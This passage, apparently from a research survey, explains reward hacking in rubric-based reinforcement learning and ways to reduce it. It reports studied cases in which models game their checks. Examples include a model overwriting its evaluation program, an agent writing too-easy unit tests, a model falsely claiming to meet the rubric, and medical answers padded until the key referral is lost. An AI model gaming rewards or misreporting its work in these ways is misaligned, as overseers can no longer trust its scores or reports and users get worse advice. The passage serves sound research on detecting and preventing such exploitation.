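With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. By the end of the medical run, almost two-thirds of the model's newly gained credit was for criteria that the whole panel judged unmet. Versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters got higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

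The starting rates may partly reflect inconsistent judging rather than anything the model had learned. A judge whose verdicts on borderline criteria vary will credit some of those criteria for the first time at every checkpoint. The rise during training is therefore stronger evidence of exploitation than the 39% itself.

HealthBench scores, which didn't depend on the training judge or the panel, showed a similar split. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge kept improving until about step 350, when it reached 0.319, and stayed near that level.

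A model sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer left unstated, and in 29% it accepted something related to the requirement but not the same. If a rubric for the Chicago weekend asked for a museum's opening hours and ticket price, the judge might accept the hours alone, assume that the traveller would check the price, or accept general advice about museums. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions.

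The panel is also an imperfect standard. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a version of F1 that counts passes and failures equally. The strong training judge scored just over 80, so when it disagrees with the panel, the panel may sometimes be wrong. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Mahmoud's team also trained only once in each setting, so they couldn't measure how much the results depend on chance.

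### What the rubric leaves out

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the three panel models compare answers from the untrained medical model and the one trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

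The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02.

In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria that rewarded answers for including specific content carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that required accuracy or the absence of a fault carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of content criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and fault criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Multiplied by the weights, these changes give a gain of about 13.4 points from adding content and a loss of less than 0.2 from the other criteria. Answers also became 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims.

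A similar rubric for the Chicago weekend might award points for naming restaurants, museums and transport routes. An agent could earn every point with a ten-page plan in which half the opening hours are wrong. A stronger judge wouldn't help if the rubric had no criterion for correct hours.

A stronger judge limited the damage in these experiments. It roughly halved the fall in overall quality in medicine and reduced it even more in science. But even the science model trained with the stronger judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version when the panel judged without a rubric.

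The judges working without a rubric were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This seems sensible for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers, and no human raters compared the two models' answers to confirm the ranking. The link between longer answers and lower quality is also only a correlation. Retraining with more weight on accuracy would test that link directly.

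The HealthBench results are inconclusive because about three-quarters of the benchmark's weight also goes to criteria that reward answers for including particular content. A model can therefore improve on HealthBench for some of the same reasons that its training reward rises.

### Planting a known bias

With an ordinary judge, researchers can't easily tell which bias a model is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this visible by adding a known bias to the reward:

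$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\,b.$$

$J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the ordinary judge's rubric score, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a fixed layout, blessing phrases and explicit self-praise. For each feature, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B once on instruction-following tasks and once on HealthBench, for a total of eight runs.

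The model learned to exploit the bias in six of them. The researchers counted exploitation as starting once the biased reward had diverged from the ordinary one and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. The starting point ranged from step 68 to step 478.

The start depended on how often the feature accompanied good answers early in training. Wang's team measured this with an odds ratio. If 20% of good answers and 32% of bad answers contain self-praise, the ratio is

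$$\frac{0.20/0.80}{0.32/0.68} \approx 0.53.$$

A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both. On the instruction-following tasks, exploitation began at step 116 for particular words (ratio 1.09), step 301 for the fixed layout (0.86) and step 478 for self-praise (0.53). The order was the same in the HealthBench runs. This fits Egashira's finding that training can spread a pattern along with the correct behaviour it accompanies, although six runs are not many.

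How easily the model could produce a feature also seemed to matter. When asked directly, the model produced the required layout only 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features. The layout was also the only exploited feature that spread slowly once the model had found it.

In the two runs without exploitation, the feature may have been too rare for the model to discover. Longer training could have changed that.

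The models that exploited a bias did worse than the model trained on the ordinary reward:

| Training reward | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary reward | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Each column shows models trained on that type of task. Self-praise left both models worse than before training. However, a planted bonus of 0.5 is easy to exploit, so this experiment shows how exploitation develops but not how common it is with ordinary judges.

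### Effects beyond the training task

The damage can spread to other tasks. On WritingBench, a separate writing test, the untrained model scored 4.5. After medical training, it scored 4.1 with the ordinary reward and 3.3 with the bonus for self-praise. Scores on another test, Arena-Hard, were misleading. The instruction-following model scored 10.5 when rewarded for self-praise and 8.5 when trained on the ordinary reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that the language model that grades Arena-Hard gives higher scores to responses with some of the learned habits.

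In *Checking the Checkers*, models trained with reasoning models as judges also learned to fool the stronger judge used to evaluate them. The trained models won 89.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard's creative-writing tasks. An evaluation judge is useful only if it doesn't share the training judge's weaknesses.

Models can also pick up reward hacking from demonstrations. In another experiment the survey describes, six models imitated coding rollouts, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began hacking within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models that had not imitated these rollouts also learned to hack, but their true performance levelled off. These results cover only one kind of cheating in one kind of task, so they don't show whether a model that learns to hack a reward becomes less honest elsewhere.

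### What this means for agents

The experiments by Egashira, Mahmoud and Wang all used single answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that researchers have looked for flaws in the checks used for agents but have not yet studied the effects of training on flawed checks. An automated attacker found repairs that were known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. When scripts graded tool use, thirteen leading models exploited them at rates between 0% and 22.3%.

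Some evidence does come from agents in training. Cursor's coding agent, described earlier, found two ways to avoid penalties. DRACO is more encouraging because separate test programs confirmed that its agent improved, though a longer run might have given the agent more chances to find the judge's weaknesses.

Agents may also be able to interfere with the check itself. *Checking the Checkers* describes a coding experiment in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that evaluated its work. By the end of training, it did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Models in this study typically failed when they first tried to cheat, cheated less for a while, and then tried again and succeeded. A developer who checked only the middle of training could have concluded that the problem had gone away.

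For a flight-booking agent, the judge's more common weakness is probably that it accepts a confident final claim of success, as in the earlier tests of judges. Agents that book the right flight presumably make the same claim, so its conditional advantage is likely to be positive. Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that training would then make both the claim and correct bookings more common. Once the agent ended every rollout by saying that it had checked the date, a judge that relied on that statement would pass all eight attempts in a group, and the agent would stop learning to choose the right flight.

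## Methods that reduce exploitation

A stronger judge reduced exploitation in the medical and science experiments, but strong judges are expensive and can't penalize faults that the rubric leaves out. Trainers can also change how far a model may drift from its starting point, when training stops, how criteria combine into a reward, and which actions earn credit. So far these methods have reduced exploitation but not eliminated it.

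### Limits on drift and groups of reward models

The oldest remedy keeps the policy close to the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The trainer subtracts a penalty from the reward and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, full optimization multiplies the odds of a rewarded output by $e^{1/\beta}$ whether or not the output deserved the reward, as in the earlier analysis of majority voting. The penalty therefore slows good changes as well as bad ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training on medical questions, found that the penalty restored answer quality only by stopping the model from learning. With $\beta = 0.04$, the model's scores and answer length ended up close to those of the model before training.

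Another early remedy is to score each output with several reward models and use the average or lowest score, so that an output has to mislead more than one model. This requires developers to train and run extra models, and like the combined judges described earlier, it fails when the models share a weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites earlier research in which such groups reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

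### Stopping before quality falls

If quality rises and then falls, a trainer can stop near the peak, but the training reward may not show where the peak is. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score peaked at or just before the last checkpoint, even when the reference panel's score had peaked much earlier. Consulting the panel at every checkpoint would be expensive, so the researchers devised the self-internalization gap, a measure that does not use a judge.

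The idea is that a model that has learned what the rubric asks for should write much the same answer with or without seeing it. At each checkpoint, the model sees the rubric and writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The trainer then calculates how probable the same model finds those answers with the rubric in its prompt and without it:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{without}}(o) - \ell_{\text{with}}(o)\big],$$

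where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $o$. Suppose the average is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it. The gap is −0.3, so a typical token is only $e^{-0.3} \approx 74\%$ as probable without the rubric. If training raises the gap to −0.1, the figure becomes 90%.

Within each run, the gap rose and fell with the panel's score (correlations between 0.91 and 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. With the weak judge, the gap peaked in the middle of training and then levelled off or reversed, while with the strong judge it kept moving towards zero until the end. The pattern also appeared in larger models.

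A trainer can recognize a peak only after later checkpoints score lower, so this method requires saving earlier checkpoints. It also can't detect what the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving even though the panel, judging without the rubric, came to prefer the untrained model.

### Leaving out criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same habits at every training step. For example, a model can satisfy "well-organized" on thousands of prompts by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such habits earn reward less reliably by removing a random subset of the criteria at each step. It scores all the answers in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria so that their scores are comparable.

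Dropping criteria at random hardly changes which answers training favours on average, but it adds more noise to a lead that depends on one criterion than to a lead spread across several. Suppose two answers are each 3 points ahead of their group, one because of a criterion worth 3 points and the other because of three criteria worth 1 point each. If the trainer drops each criterion with probability 0.5, both leads average 1.5 points, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the first answer and only 0.87 for the second. Training therefore rewards broad improvement more consistently. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

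They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, grade checkpoints on separate benchmarks. HealthBench-Hard is a difficult part of HealthBench. The later scores are averages over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria left out | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, later | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
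| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout improved the later ResearchQA score by up to 7 points, but stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have improved it by 17. Dropout mainly slows the decline, so it is most useful when a trainer can't tell when to stop. On the medical task, leaving out 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than leaving out none.

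Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both reward tidy headings and the trainer drops each with probability 0.5, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together makes both disappear half the time, and this further improved results at every model size. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group, however, lowered the later HealthBench-Hard score to 27.0. DR Tulu's method of keeping the added criteria with the most varied scores might carry a similar risk.

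### When minor advice outweighs the main decision

A weighted sum lets minor merits make up for a major failure, even when the judge applies every criterion correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this effect in a 4-billion-parameter model using two scores. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria, written by practising physicians and held out of training, for judging whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

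Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not get lost in verbose text.

The researchers detected the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore omit the key recommendation, name one more checklist item and still receive a higher reward.

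Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of a medical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A dimension earns credit only if the answer meets all of its criteria:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}.$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in dimension $k$, $\tilde{w}_k$ is their total weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a dimension has three criteria and the model meets each of the first two half the time, independently. Learning to meet the third then raises the average reward by only a quarter of the dimension's weight. If the model meets each of the first two 90% of the time, the increase is 81% of the weight. Learning to meet a single criterion therefore adds little reward until the model can meet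 the others in the same dimension.

In practice, the judge reads one description of each dimension and gives a single verdict. The description ends with a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, which cancels the credit however much else the answer contains. These results are averages over three training runs:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
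| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. A single overall score did as well as ProRubric, which fits the earlier finding that overall ratings worked better than weighted sums. But in science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the simpler alternatives recovered at most 3.2.

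ProRubric still left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model. Its dimensions add up like ordinary criteria, so extra material still raises the score, and answers grew to about three times their original length. Cloning published answers from the same dataset gave much higher appropriateness (66.3) and similar coverage, but lowered accuracy on two sets of exam questions by more than 5 points each. ProRubric did not cause such drops.

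*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for questions about images, setting the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Strict rules have a drawback in GRPO, because more attempts get the same score. When the ProRubric researchers merged all the dimensions into one, about two-thirds of the groups of attempts received identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them.

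### Repairing the rubric

Before training begins, *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for criteria missing from the rubric, which better aggregation can't supply. One model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. If the answer gets full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

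In the paper's example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

The researchers measured a rubric's accuracy by how often it scored the better of two answers higher. Accuracy averaged 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly, 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for rubrics that had gone through the attacks and repairs. It fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing bad answers.

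The repaired rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons after GRPO training. This is only indirect evidence that the repairs reduce exploitation, since Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not track wrongly credited criteria during training. Over hundreds of training steps, a policy may find exploits that the attacker missed, and the system can't repair a defect that its quality judge doesn't detect.

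*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) instead revises the rubric as the model changes. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers from the current model and a reference model and turns the differences into new criteria. On both general and expert questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than one trained on fixed human-written rubrics or on a judge's overall ratings. The test rubrics contained none of the new criteria, so the gains didn't come from testing the model on criteria the method had added.

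Comparing the model with a reference model can expose a flaw that all its current answers share. But GRPO can discourage that flaw only if at least one answer in a group avoids it, as is also true with DR Tulu's changing rubrics.

### Requiring evidence

A judge can also reward an unsupported claim. Wang and colleagues compared cloning with distillation as preparation for rubric training. In one run, a model had to derive a physics formula. It wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, included the full derivation and met the rubric criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. An answer from the distilled model that contained explicit formulas scored 0.648.

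By step 600, a search for tell-tale phrases flagged 75.2% of the answers from the model that had started with cloning and 1.7% of those from the distilled model. The same judge then regraded the flagged answers, with an instruction not to give credit for claims alone. This lowered the overall score of the model that had started with cloning from 0.830 to 0.404, and that of the distilled model from 0.894 to 0.889.

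For their final evaluation, the researchers required a different judge to quote the text that satisfied each criterion about content, and they checked that the quotations appeared in the answer. They did not use this judge for training, so its effect as a reward is unknown. The check also confirms only that the quoted text exists, so a judge could accurately quote a travel plan that gives the wrong opening hours for a museum.

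A trainer could require the judge to quote evidence from the agent's observations before giving credit. The agent's claim "I checked the date" would then not count, but a confirmation page showing 12 June would. If the site never displays the date, the judge would have nothing to quote.

Yu, Wang and colleagues let a program make the final comparison where possible. A model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time, and the program compares it with the correct value. The model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy that value instead of extracting one from the answer. On answers designed to mislead the grader, this system wrongly gave credit 18.0% of the time, compared with 21.2% without the program and 22.4% when the grading model could see all the reference values. Accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95% in all three cases, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown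 the difference. The researchers used a fixed set of misleading answers and did not test a policy that adapts to the grader.

### Approving steps without rewarding later results

An agent can exploit a reward over several steps, with an early action that looks harmless and makes a later check easier to pass. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this by changing which rewards count towards an action. (The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.) Instead of the return $G_t$ defined earlier, which includes all later rewards, MONA counts only the immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

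$$G_t^{\text{MONA}} = r_t + m(h_t, a_t).$$

The approval $m$ is the overseer's judgment of how good the action $a_t$ is, given the history $h_t$. The overseer looks ahead to judge whether the action is a sensible step towards the goal, but what happens afterwards does not change the credit the action receives in training.

In one experiment, an agent wrote unit tests and then wrote code, which earned a reward for passing those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that were too easy, since these made the reward for the code easier to get. With MONA, the tests earned only the overseer's approval, and the agent did not learn this trick. The overseer only had to judge whether the tests looked useful and didn't have to detect a plan to cheat.

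The drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn a good strategy unless the overseer sees its value in advance. For example, opening an expensive fare first might reveal a baggage rule and raise the success rate from 60% to 80%. Ordinary training could reinforce this action based on the results, but MONA would reinforce it only if the overseer already understood why it helps. Methods such as GiGPO and DRACO are effective in large part because they use results to credit earlier steps, which MONA is designed not to do.

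MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that need only one step. If an agent can win approval with a confident false statement, training will still reinforce that statement. Scoring each step separately is also not enough to prevent multi-step exploits. If an action gets credit for the scores of later steps, the agent can still learn to make later checks easier to pass.

### Checking a training run

The most direct test is to have a reference judge grade the model at regular intervals. Yang, Guo and colleagues did this every 20 steps and checked whether its scores diverged from the training judge's. A constant difference may only mean that one judge is stricter, but in their medical run the reference judge's score began to fall after about step 240 while the training judge's kept rising.

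The reference judge should come from a different model family than the training judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness also fell when scored by a judge from the training judge's family, but by less than when scored by a judge from another family. If the trainer uses a reference judge to choose the best checkpoint, a different judge should score the final result, since the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be too high.

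A reference judge that uses the same rubric will overlook the same omissions, so the trainer also needs comparisons without the rubric. Judges can disagree too much for these comparisons to settle whether to keep the trained model. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared a science model trained on a weighted sum with its untrained version, one judge preferred the untrained model's answers in 1.2% of pairs and another preferred them in 90.3%.

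Experts can examine the cases where judges disagree, along with a random sample of the rest, because judges can also agree on a mistake. The random sample has to be large enough to be informative. If experts check 60 randomly chosen criteria that the judge credited and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 5%, since a sample of that size would contain no errors about 5% of the time at that rate ($0.95^{60} \approx 0.05$). For a flight-booking agent, the experts would also need the airline's records.
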